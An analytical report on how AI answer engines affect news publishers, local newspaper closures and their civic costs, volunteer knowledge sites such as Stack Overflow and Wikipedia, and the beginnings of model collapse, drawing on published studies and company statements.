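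The calculation could also be wrong about what a search visit is worth. Someone who arrives from Google, reads one article and leaves probably brings in less than a regular reader. But some of those visitors would later have subscribed, and that income would disappear only gradually. The estimate also leaves out readers who have switched from search engines to chatbots.

### Hiring and layoffs at large publishers

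Direct evidence on newsroom jobs comes mainly from large publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) examined job advertisements from 30 of them, including CNN, the New York Times and ESPN. It found no shift away from hiring writers and editors, compared with other staff, after ChatGPT appeared. Monthly postings for editorial jobs were on average 7.6 higher, relative to postings for other jobs, after November 2022 than before.

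That does not mean newsrooms were growing, because hiring of all kinds fell after the pandemic and editorial hiring only fell more slowly. Comparing two groups of jobs at the same companies can show whether publishers replaced journalists in particular, but it could miss a loss of income that made a publisher hire fewer people of every kind. Job advertisements also don't record layoffs. Zhao and Berman partly acknowledge this when they note that postings measure demand for labour, not actual employment.

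They also compared changes in publishers' pages with changes on the top 100 retail sites. Interactive elements such as buttons and forms grew 68% more on news sites, and advertising and tracking components grew 50% more. The code that marks articles and sections fell by 31%, though this result is statistically weaker. Publishers did not seem to be adding large amounts of cheap AI-written text. But counting page elements cannot show whether publishers did more or less original reporting.

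The study's timing limits what we can learn from it about answer engines. Its main analysis stops at May 2024 because Zhao and Berman wanted to exclude the effects of AI Overviews. Until then, search referrals to the 30 publishers had been broadly stable, while the number of people going directly to their sites had declined. After that, both fell. Google also made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024, so AI Overviews may not account for all of the later fall in search visits.

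Some publishers have since blamed cuts on lost traffic. Business Insider laid off about 21% of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees that the company had to be able to endure "extreme traffic drops outside of our control", and that about 70% of the business was sensitive to traffic to some degree. The company also dropped most of its shopping coverage because it relied on search. A site like this belongs near the top of the table, where losing search visits could plausibly force large cuts.

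Even here, AI answers explain only part of the decline. The Wall Street Journal, using Similarweb estimates, reported that Business Insider's search visits fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years. The 55% fall is also much larger than the 38% fall the experiment found on searches with an overview, so other changes to search or to readers' habits must have contributed, unless Business Insider's readers are unusually likely to read only the summary.

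McClatchy, which runs 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, is a more relevant case for local reporting. It laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026, at the Miami Herald, the Kansas City Star and more than a dozen other outlets. Two months later, executives told staff that unique visitors had fallen 39% in a year and paid digital subscribers 17% (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). The company also has heavy debts and had been cutting costs aggressively since a hedge fund bought it in 2020.

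AI Overviews could account for only a fraction of McClatchy's 39% drop in visitors. If 40% of its audience came from search, losing 16% to 38% of those visitors would reduce the total by about 6% to 15%. Overviews were also already common a year earlier, so much of that loss should have happened before the drop began.

An unnamed person close to McClatchy's executives told the New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI but about "business performance in some areas". This probably means that McClatchy did not use AI to replace the journalists it dismissed, but AI answers could still have weakened its business. McClatchy is also now adopting AI to reduce costs. It plans to automate "non-core as well as core functions" and has launched lifestyle websites that carry AI-generated articles. If it needs fewer journalists as a result, the cause will be its decision about how to produce its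 sites, and more search traffic might not reverse that decision.

### The share due to AI so far

If, without AI, closures would have stayed at the 130 that Medill reported in 2024, and AI caused every closure beyond that, then AI was responsible for 6 of the closures in the 2025 report and 40 of those in the 2026 report. Together these are a little over 1% of all the papers lost since 2004. The true share could be higher than this crude estimate, because closures might otherwise have slowed. But the estimate is generous, because it also attributes to AI any increase caused by newsprint prices, retiring owners or extra months in the latest count.

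The Local Journalist Index has fallen by about 32 reporters per 100,000 residents since 2002, including 0.4 in the latest year. Even if AI caused all of the latest fall and the change in method had no effect, AI would account for just over 1% of the total. Newspapers lost 7% of their jobs in the year up to the 2025 report. That is at most about 7,000 jobs, including those outside the newsroom, or 2.5% of the jobs lost since 2005.

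AI answers have probably caused only a few per cent of the loss of American local newspapers and reporters so far. They probably account for a much larger share of recent cuts at large publishers that depend on search traffic, but company announcements don't give enough detail to separate their effect from those of debt, weak advertising and earlier changes to search. A better test would compare newsroom jobs at papers more and less exposed to AI Overviews, as the Craigslist studies did for Craigslist. It may still be early for such a test, because Craigslist's effects emerged over a decade or more and AI Overviews were only about two years old when Medill finished its latest count.

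## What goes unrecorded when a local newspaper closes

AI has caused few newspaper closures so far, but closures from any cause show what a place loses when its reporters go. Nobody can count the facts that went unreported, so researchers have looked for side effects. When a newspaper that covered a council or a factory closes and nobody replaces it, lenders might charge the council higher interest, and officials and managers might take more risks.

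### Borrowing costs, company violations and corruption

Whether a newspaper closes depends partly on the local economy. A town whose main employer shuts down loses shoppers, advertisers and tax income, so its newspaper may close and its council may pay more to borrow, even if neither event caused the other. Researchers therefore compare the change in places that lost a newspaper with the change over the same years in places that didn't. This works only if both groups would have changed in the same way had no newspaper closed, so the main studies all add further checks.

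Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, examined how 204 closures of daily newspapers between 1996 and 2015 affected interest rates on local government bonds. From three years after a closure, rates on new bonds were 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 10.6 basis points on revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a particular project. The paper's cost estimate of about $650,000 per bond issue assumes an increase of ten basis points on an average issue of $65 million over ten years. At 5.5 basis points, the cost is about $360,000.

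Gao and colleagues compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbouring county of similar population that had its own, to rule out a regional slump as the cause. The gap in borrowing costs was 7.3 basis points. Closures had no significant effect in counties that still had plenty of other newspapers. Gao and colleagues also used the arrival of Craigslist, which raised the chance of a closure by about ten percentage points for reasons unrelated to a county's finances. Closures caused by Craigslist raised borrowing costs by four to six basis points. This test assumes that Craigslist affected borrowing costs only by closing newspapers, but Djourelova, Durante and Martin found that it also shrank newsrooms that stayed open, so part of the effect may come from weaker newspapers.

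The biggest weakness is the definition of a closure. Of the 296 dailies that dropped out of the data, 152 had only cut back to fewer than four days a week, and 68 had closed or become part of another newspaper. The study reports that excluding the cutbacks did not significantly change the results.

Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extends the finding to a national annual estimate. It applies an increase of 8.6 basis points to about 2,000 counties with no daily newspaper in the study's data. Most of those counties had no daily at any time between 1996 and 2015, and Gao and colleagues left such counties out of their analysis. The effect of losing a newspaper may not apply to counties that never had one in that period, so the $1.1 billion estimate is much less secure than the study behind it.

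Companies also seem to behave worse after a local newspaper closes. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied 26,450 violations of federal rules, such as those on pollution and workplace safety, at sites owned by listed companies. In the three years after a closure, violations at local sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to sites elsewhere, including other sites of the same companies. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and among large or heavily covered companies, which had received the most press attention. A slump or a general rise in local fraud probably does not explain this pattern, because either should also have affected the less-covered companies in those counties.

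But the study covers only 33 closures, in 45 counties, according to Good Jobs First, the watchdog group that compiles the violation records. It also counts only violations that regulators caught. If reporters used to alert regulators, regulators would have caught a smaller share of violations after a closure, and misconduct would have increased more than the study measured.

Matherly and Greenwood (2023), in *No News is Bad News*, counted federal corruption charges in 90 court districts from 1996 to 2018, a period in which 65 major dailies closed. After a closure, charges rose by 6.8% and cases by 7.3% relative to other districts. The two groups of districts had followed similar trends beforehand. Drug charges did not rise, which makes it less likely that prosecutors had simply become more aggressive. A similar comparison in Brazil found an increase of about 13%, though the statistical evidence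 was weaker.

Prosecutors bring more corruption cases after a newspaper closes. They can still find corruption without reporters because most federal cases begin with the FBI or another agency. Matherly and Greenwood suspect cases increase because officials overestimate how often reporters expose wrongdoing and take more risks once the reporters have gone. They found only limited evidence for this, and no effect when they tested two other explanations, worse candidates and weaker scrutiny.

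Charges were already clearly higher two years after a closure, but in a sample of about 1,400 cases, the illegal activity had begun an average of nine years before the charge. Few of the early cases can therefore involve schemes that started after the newspaper closed, although some officials may have grown careless about schemes already under way. New schemes are a better explanation for later years, when the estimated increase in charges reached 13% to 20%.

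All three studies cover dailies, while most newspapers closing now are small weeklies. Matherly and Greenwood excluded smaller papers because those papers rarely have the resources to investigate. Losing a weekly may therefore have less effect on corruption, but it can still leave nobody recording what the council does.

### Less reliable official statistics

Answer engines can still use government statistics after a newspaper closes, but those statistics may become less accurate. *As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026) describes a study by Hoon Ki Ha, Joshua Khavis and Jesse Norris that compared counties that lost a newspaper with nearby counties that did not. The study covers 159 closures between 2002 and 2017 (Deutscher Präventionstag, *Newspapers as Capable Guardians?*, 2026). After a closure, overall crime and death rates did not change, but police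 classed more reported rapes as "unfounded", meaning false or baseless, and officials attributed more deaths to suicide and fewer to homicide.

The researchers' explanation is that officials have less to fear from misreporting when no newspaper is likely to expose it. They worked from national statistics rather than individual case files, so the evidence is circumstantial. If they are right, an answer engine could mislead people even when it quotes the official figures correctly.

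*Newspapers as Capable Guardians?* partly conflicts with *Local News Deserts and Community Social Capital Erosion* (2026), which covers US counties from 1990 to 2016 and found that property crime and victimless crime rose after the loss of local newspapers, while voter turnout fell and political polarisation increased. Fullerton Observer's *The Hidden Costs of News Deserts* (2026) describes the increases in crime as modest and notes that violent crime did not detectably rise. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of loss, which may explain why only one found a change in crime. But if police classify crimes differently once a newspaper has gone, crime statistics are an unreliable measure of the effects of closures.

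Television stations can cut local reporting without closing. The British Academy's *Who watches the watchmen?* reports that after the Sinclair group took over stations, the towns they covered became 25% less likely to feature in a crime story, relative to towns they did not cover. The share of violent crimes that police cleared fell by 3.4 percentage points, about 7.5% of its usual level. The share for property crimes, which made up few of the stations' crime stories, did not fall in the same way. A declining local economy would not easily explain this difference, because it would have affected both kinds of policing.

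### A council vote with and without a reporter

Suppose a town council votes 5 to 2 to give a $4 million waste-collection contract to a firm that was not the lowest bidder. A reporter at the meeting hears one member object to the price. She asks the town clerk for the bid scores and phones the losing firm, whose manager mentions that another town cancelled its contract with the winner over missed collections. She calls that town, which confirms the cancellation. Her article appears the next morning. When a resident asks an answer engine why the bin lorries are changing, it retrieves the article, and its answer includes the vote, the cheaper bid and the cancelled contract.

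The vote would have been on record even without the reporter. Anyone could have requested the file of bid scores, but nobody outside the town hall had seen them until she asked. People in another town knew about the cancelled contract, but no one had connected it with this vote. Without her reporting, the answer engine has to work from other material.

| Record | What a resident could learn from it | Whose account it is |
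|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The motion, the price and how each member voted, perhaps weeks later | The clerk's, with the council's approval |
| Staff report for the meeting | Why officials recommended the winning firm | The officials who recommended it |
| Press release | The new service and its start date | The council's press office |
| Company announcement | The value of the contract | The winning firm |
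| Recording | Everything said aloud at the meeting | All the speakers, with nobody checking them |
| Social media posts | Complaints, rumours and perhaps the lower bid | Residents who care enough to post |

An answer engine could use these to report, truthfully, that the council chose the firm because it offered the best overall value, and link to the staff report. It might add the member's objection if the council posts a transcript, but either way the resident would have no sign that anything was missing.

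W. P. Carey Magazine reports that local firms increased voluntary disclosures, such as press releases and performance forecasts, by a quarter after their newspaper closed. These disclosures are useful to investors, but the company decides what to include. Cities can shape AI answers more directly, through their own chatbots. Route Fifty (2026) criticises the chatbots of three American cities for how they handle homelessness. The one in Winter Haven, Florida, contained specific talking points about removing encampments, and Denver's treated the subject as a request for a city service.

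In Bell, California, a city of about 37,000 people, records of the city manager's pay existed but went unreported for years. The city's community newspaper closed in the late 1990s. Over 17 years, the manager's salary rose from $72,000 to $787,637. According to Rebuild Local News, officials approved the raises at public meetings. The public learned of them in 2010, after Los Angeles Times reporters requested the contracts. Prosecutors charged eight officials and accused them of taking $5.5 million in public money.

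Harvey, Illinois, had no newspaper of its own for decades. City officials diverted at least $1.7 million of bond money meant for a hotel, and the city stopped doing the yearly audits that state law required. The federal securities regulator eventually stepped in. An answer engine searching for the missing audits would have found nothing, but a reporter could have asked the city for them and reported that they did not exist.

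Reporting can also disappear from a newspaper that stays open. American newspapers published a third fewer stories about school boards in 2017 than in 2003, according to research quoted in Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News*, and coverage of schools fell by 56% at papers with a circulation below 15,000. In *The Local News Crisis and Political Scandal*, Hayes reports that state and congressional scandals now get about a quarter of the coverage they once did, and links the drop to shrinking newsrooms. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area that the Medill Local News Initiative compares in size to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, said of the most remote counties that "no one's getting there routinely".

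### Answers about places with little reporting

Hardly anyone seems to have directly tested answer engines on places without a local newspaper. An obvious test would be to ask the same questions about two neighbouring counties, one with a newspaper and one without, and check the answers against recordings of council meetings.

The closest large test concerns international news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on BBC articles published the same day in six languages. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right. Average accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a smaller check where chatbots had to answer in their own words.

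More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, so their details differed from those in the Hindi report. Something similar could happen in a news desert, where a chatbot might rely on a regional or national article with incorrect local details.

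BBC pages are easy for search systems to find, so the researchers expect worse results on less prominent outlets. Newer models may well be better at finding the right page, but that will not help if nobody has written it.

The study also tested questions that contained a false detail. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. People who get their local news from rumour may ask such questions. A resident who has wrongly heard that the council voted to close the library, for example, may ask a chatbot when it will close, and there may be no article to correct the mistake.

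Waldman (2025), in *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem*, argues that as local news declines, AI systems will rely more on press releases, social media and aggregation sites. He offers no test of this prediction, and he runs Rebuild Local News, which wants AI companies to invest in local journalism. He cites a 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading chatbots repeated Russian propaganda 32% of the time, citing fake local news sites. The audit asked about false stories that those sites had spread, so the figure does not apply to ordinary local questions, but it does show that a fabricated local newspaper could pass as a source.

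### AI tools for covering meetings and records

The Chronicle's *Original AI*, a newspaper opinion piece, points out that "AI is not sitting in the third row of the City Council meeting". But many councils post recordings of their meetings, and software can transcribe and search them at little cost. With that help, a few reporters might cover councils that nobody has covered for years.

LocalView collects videos and transcripts of local government meetings from YouTube, and the Council Data Project makes transcripts searchable, but neither summarises them. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises public comments from 110 council meetings in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle. Software transcribes the recordings, separates the speakers and picks out comments from members of the public.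 When a user types in an issue, a language model drafts an imaginary comment about it, and the system finds the ten real comments most similar to the draft. Searching with the draft raised the share of retrieved comments that were relevant from 49% to 84%. Another model summarises the ten comments and links each claim to the transcript and the video so users can check it.

In a trial with 72 residents, the share who correctly answered a question about how council meetings work rose from 53% to 74% after they used the tool, and the share who felt their voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%. The trial had no comparison group, and people may do better simply because they are answering a question for the second time. The increase in feeling heard is also hard to interpret, because the residents had only read other people's comments and their councils had done nothing new.

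VoicesView would be little help with the waste contract because it leaves out everything council members say, including the objection to the price. Public comments made up about 27 of the 125 hours of recordings from Ann Arbor, and people who speak at such meetings tend to be older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than other residents. The developers could extend the tool to council members fairly easily, and a summary of the whole meeting would probably have included the objection. But it would still leave out the bid scores and the other town's experience.

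No published trial seems to have tested whether such tools let a newsroom cover more councils, but the gain can be roughly estimated. An Ann Arbor meeting lasts about 2.3 hours on average. If reading an AI summary and checking the important passages took half an hour, a reporter could monitor four or five meetings in the time it takes to attend one. But if each meeting also leads to four hours of phone calls, records requests and writing, the total time per meeting falls from 6.3 hours to 4.5, and the reporter can cover only about 1.4 times as many meetings in the same depth. The gain would be larger if the reporter could tell from the summaries which meetings needed no follow-up.

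Some companies have gone further and used AI to produce the local news itself, with poor results so far. An AI company called Nota set up news sites for news deserts, then shut them down after Axios and Poynter found dozens of plagiarised quotes, phrases and photos, many taken from local journalists. Prism News, which says AI writes and publishes all its stories, told readers in Gallup, New Mexico, that recent flooding had killed a resident. The resident had died in a different flood in another year, according to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news*. These are individual failures that better systems may avoid, but both companies' sites were meant to serve places with few reporters to notice the errors.

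AI may be more valuable for reading public documents that reporters have no time for. A system reading every council's published contracts could flag a salary ten times the normal level. In Bell, that might have exposed the scandal years earlier, provided the city had put the figures online. If an agency hasn't published a document, AI can draft a request for it in seconds, but the agency can still refuse or ignore it. In the study behind the University of Florida's *Dark Deserts*, a student asked state agencies across the country for the same seven types of record. Agencies were more likely to break public records law in states with fewer newspapers per person. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that automated requests may get the worst response in the places that most need them.

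## What happens to volunteer sites such as Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

People answer questions on Stack Overflow and edit Wikipedia without pay, so what they lose to AI is harder to count than the income a newspaper loses when its readers leave. Answerers need other people to keep asking questions, and many also want recognition, practice or the satisfaction of helping someone who is stuck. When programmers ask a chatbot instead, answerers have less to do, and the site attracts fewer beginners who might later become answerers. A volunteer site has no obvious substitute for questions, whereas a newspaper can try to replace lost advertising income with subscriptions.

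### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, readers' votes earn an author reputation points, and the programmer who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
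| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell by 47% in the nearly nine years before ChatGPT, or about 7% a year. In the nearly four years since, they have fallen by 99%, or about 70% a year. If the slower decline had continued, programmers would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026, rather than 969. This projection is crude because the earlier decline was not steady, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

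The earlier decline had several possible causes. According to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), the site began enforcing its rules strictly in 2014, and moderators and other users closed or voted down nearly half of new users' questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that programmers were turning to video and, from about 2020, to groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. The growing archive may also have contributed, since a programmer who finds an old answer doesn't need to ask.

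In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs published an early causal estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. Noroozian and colleagues report that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. A worldwide slump in programming work would not explain the gap, because it should have affected all the sites. Some programmers in Russia and China probably got around the restrictions, in which case the true effect was larger.

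The decline has gone much further since then. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that by November 2025, the number of Stack Overflow questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below what the site's earlier trend predicted. They did not compare the site with another, so their estimate may include the effects of other causes that arose after 2022. But AI use grew quickly over the same period. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Many now have an assistant inside the program where they write code, so they don't need to open a browser to ask a question. Some of the models behind such tools were trained on Stack Overflow answers, and in 2024 OpenAI partnered with the company to use its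 material directly.

### Whether the lost questions were new

A question about an undocumented fault in new software can help everyone who meets the fault later, while the thousandth question about how to sort a list adds almost nothing to the archive. *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) builds this distinction into an economic model in which only answers to novel problems enlarge the public archive. In the model, AI resolves both novel and routine problems in private, but more of the routine ones.

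Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled 30 questions a day about Python, the site's most discussed language, and used an AI model to grade their difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Nearly all of the fall in easier questions was in subjects that already had plenty of material on the site. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar result from Neha Sharma's research, in which routine questions seem to have moved to AI tools while more novel problems still need people.

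These are shares of a shrinking total, however. If the Python shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86%. Even if all 969 questions posted on the site in September 2026 were advanced, the drop since November 2022 would be 94%. Some of that loss would have happened anyway. For every 100 questions that the earlier trend predicted for late 2025, about 15 would have been advanced, and programmers asked about 11 advanced questions, or about 28% fewer.

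The difficulty of questions is also hard to judge. Han and colleagues had four people grade the difficulty of 324 questions, and all four agreed on only 124, which the team used to check the AI grader. The AI grader may do worse on the other 200, where people disagreed. A second measure, the complexity of the code in the questions, rose by only about 5% relative to its earlier trend.

Questions can be difficult without being new. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) measured novelty more directly, by looking for topic labels that first appeared on the site after ChatGPT's release. In the following year, these labels appeared on 1.9% of questions from people who mainly asked and 3.3% of questions from people who mainly answered. Most questions therefore concerned existing technology, although old software can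 still produce new problems.

Programmers still solve new problems, often with AI, but the solution now tends to stay in a private conversation that other programmers cannot read. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* quotes del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors, who call this "a significant shift of knowledge from public to private domains". Cornelißen points out that a Stack Overflow answer carried a date and comments from people who had found that it no longer worked. AI companies may learn from the private conversations, so coding models need not get worse.

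### Experts who leave

Kenny Ching, a business researcher at the University of Auckland, tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. He found that those with high reputation scores withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). According to InfrastructureNews (2026), his explanation is that AI lets anyone produce an answer that looks expert, so people who spent years learning a subject may feel that nobody values their contributions.

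Activity records can show that experts left but not why. InfrastructureNews reports that experts began leaving faster in 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. Anyone who left before then must have had another reason or been reacting to an earlier AI tool.

Kim and colleagues' results count partly against Ching's explanation. The researchers studied people who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT, and separated those who mainly asked from those who mainly answered. After the release, regular answerers wrote fewer answers, but the share that askers accepted rose immediately by about two percentage points. Regular askers' answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the share accepted fell by two points. Askers could apparently still recognise an expert's answer, perhaps from the reputation score beside the name. But regular answerers may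 still have received less recognition in total, because they wrote far fewer answers.

Experts may also have left for reasons largely unrelated to recognition. In Sun's model, AI makes people more productive at their own work, so they give up more of it for each hour they spend answering questions unpaid. Others fell out with the company. *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (2025) describes a 2023 strike by moderators and contributors during a dispute over AI policy that followed years of grievances. Some strikers moved to rival sites such as Codidact and TopAnswers.

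It is unclear whether experts have left faster than everyone else. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found that users at all experience levels posted less, and that post quality, judged by users' votes, did not fall significantly. Their study covers the months just after ChatGPT's release, when experts may not yet have reacted.

### Newcomers who do not stay

Junlei Du and co-authors at Beijing Normal University examined seven smaller sites on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, from 2016 to 2025. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving:

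| Sites | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% |

Du and co-authors conclude that retention fell most where AI can most easily produce a site's kind of knowledge. The falls in percentage points follow that order. But in proportion, the cooking and travel sites lost about a quarter of the newcomers they would once have kept, slightly more than the science sites. The clear difference is between the two computing sites, which lost nearly half, and the other five. One of the computing sites is about AI itself, and after ChatGPT's release it may have attracted many people who had just one question about chatbots.

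Among regular users, meaning people with at least ten recorded interactions on the computing sites, the share who stayed fell from 57.7% before ChatGPT to 54.1% after, which is not a statistically significant change. More than four in ten regulars were already leaving before ChatGPT, so a site could keep its size only by turning newcomers into regulars. On the Data Science site, the connected core of users who answer one another shrank from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024.

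The loss is larger when fewer people arrive. Activity on the computing sites fell by about 80% from its 2020 peak. If arrivals fell by the same proportion, a site that once had 1,000 newcomers and kept 115 of them would now have 200 and keep 12.

Ching's findings about experts and Du's findings about regulars may both be accurate. Someone who goes from writing 50 answers a year to writing five has largely withdrawn, but may still count as active a year later. Ten interactions are also much easier to reach than a high reputation on Stack Overflow.

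Sun's model suggests a way to tell whether a site is short of questions or of answerers. If the number of questions falls while the chance of getting an answer holds steady or rises, the main cause is people taking their questions elsewhere. If both fall on a site where answerers were already scarce, losing answerers must be part of the cause. Du and co-authors found that the typical wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours on all three kinds of site, which is consistent with a shortage of answerers. But harder questions also take longer to answer, and longer waits don't necessarily mean that fewer questions get answered.

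### Stack Overflow's reply

The company that runs Stack Overflow responded on 29 October 2026 with a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the post, as reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community argues that critics confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of that knowledge. In the company's latest survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers.

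More than 30,000 people took that survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but respondents are probably more attached to the site than other programmers. Their answers fit the larger share of advanced questions that Han and colleagues found, and do not conflict with the fall in the number of those questions. Checking an AI answer against an old page is useful too, but it adds nothing to the archive unless the reader posts a correction.

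The company behind Stack Overflow is right that its existing answers still reach programmers through AI systems, and it sells a private version of its product to businesses. It could do well financially while the public site receives almost no new questions, but the archive would become outdated as software changes and links break. The company has also launched a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents can post and verify solutions. If it works, some solutions that now stay in private conversations could become public again, without a person asking or answering anything. The company's chief executive told ITPro that "Stack is far from dead", but ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* found that many developers now see the site mainly as an archive.

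### Wikipedia and open-source software

Wikipedia depends less on questions than Stack Overflow does, because an editor can write an article that nobody asked for. But some readers become editors, so Wikipedia could lose future editors if readers stop visiting. AI Overviews appear to have reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5%, and chatbots may have taken more readers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* summarises a 2025 study by Lyu and co-authors of popular, recently created articles. After ChatGPT's launch, articles that resembled its output lost more views than those that resembled it less, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. Perhaps editors care less about the size of their audience than this argument implies, or perhaps a loss of readers takes several years to reduce the number of editors.

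AI may also help established editors more than beginners. Kim and colleagues cite an interview study in which experienced Wikipedia editors used AI to explore and write about new topics. Newcomers had more trouble because their AI-assisted edits broke the site's guidelines and other editors rejected them. Noroozian and colleagues warn that AI-written text can look convincing while containing errors, which gives volunteers more to check. Small communities, such as those behind minority-language editions, have the fewest people to check it.

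Costs are rising as well. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that crawlers generated 65% of its most expensive traffic, and that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown 50% since January 2024. The increase leaves less money for other work, but neither figure measures whether people are editing less.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, resembles both volunteer sites and publishers. Many maintainers are unpaid, but some earn money from users who read their documentation and then buy support or related products. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program and an AI system writes it, often using open-source components that the person never looks at. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren et al., 2026) presents a model in which AI makes software cheaper to produce but also reduces the contact with users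 that keeps maintainers contributing. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how many maintainers have stopped. AI could also help maintainers directly by fixing bugs they have no time for.

### Why Reddit gained comments

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has done better. In a study that *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* also describes, Zhang and co-authors (2026) found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. A possible reason is that Google's overviews cite and link to Reddit unusually often, following a data-sharing agreement between the two companies. Reddit seldom ranks at the top of ordinary search results, so a link in an overview can bring it new readers, whereas Wikipedia already ranked near the top and had more search traffic to lose.

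People also go to Reddit for company and argument, which an AI summary does not provide. Han and colleagues note that sites built around social interaction did not decline the way Stack Overflow did after ChatGPT appeared.

The number of comments on a site could rise even as experts contribute less, so more comments do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Research that Kim and colleagues cite found that, after ChatGPT's release, newcomers posted more in Reddit's factual forums, while experts became less active in some forums with many loyal users. Some of the new comments may also come from bots. Huxiu quotes the software developer Pieter Levels, who complains that promotional bots have taken over Reddit.

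Reddit's prominence in Google's answers may have protected it more than its users' first-hand accounts did. Stack Exchange's cooking and travel sites also rely on personal experience, but their activity fell by about 40% from its 2020 peak. Some of that decline may be a return to normal after the pandemic.

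## What less human writing does to the training of models

A shortage of new human writing and a growing supply of AI-written text are separate problems for model training. If a court reporter retires and nobody replaces her, later models will lack what her articles would have reported, even if the web contains no AI-written text. A company that publishes a million AI-written pages doesn't remove any human text, but developers who collect web pages for training then have to pick out the human ones or train on the mixture.

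The risk of model collapse depends on the mix of human and AI-generated data used in training. People often cite collapse as proof that AI will always need new human writing, but that claim is broader than the research supports. For example, *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) justifies its economic model of how platforms should reward creators by stating that AI-generated data "cannot substitute for human-created content".

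### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example of model collapse involves no text. Suppose heights in a town follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 100. A model of these heights consists of two numbers, the mean and the variance. Training each model on the output of the last one works like this:

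1. Measure 100 people chosen at random.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of those 100 heights. These two numbers are the model.
3. Draw 100 artificial heights from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. Throw away the old heights and repeat from step 2 with the artificial ones.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. On average it is slightly too low, because a sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n heights, the expected estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, or 99% of it when n is 100. Each round therefore loses an expected 1% of the remaining variance, and after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

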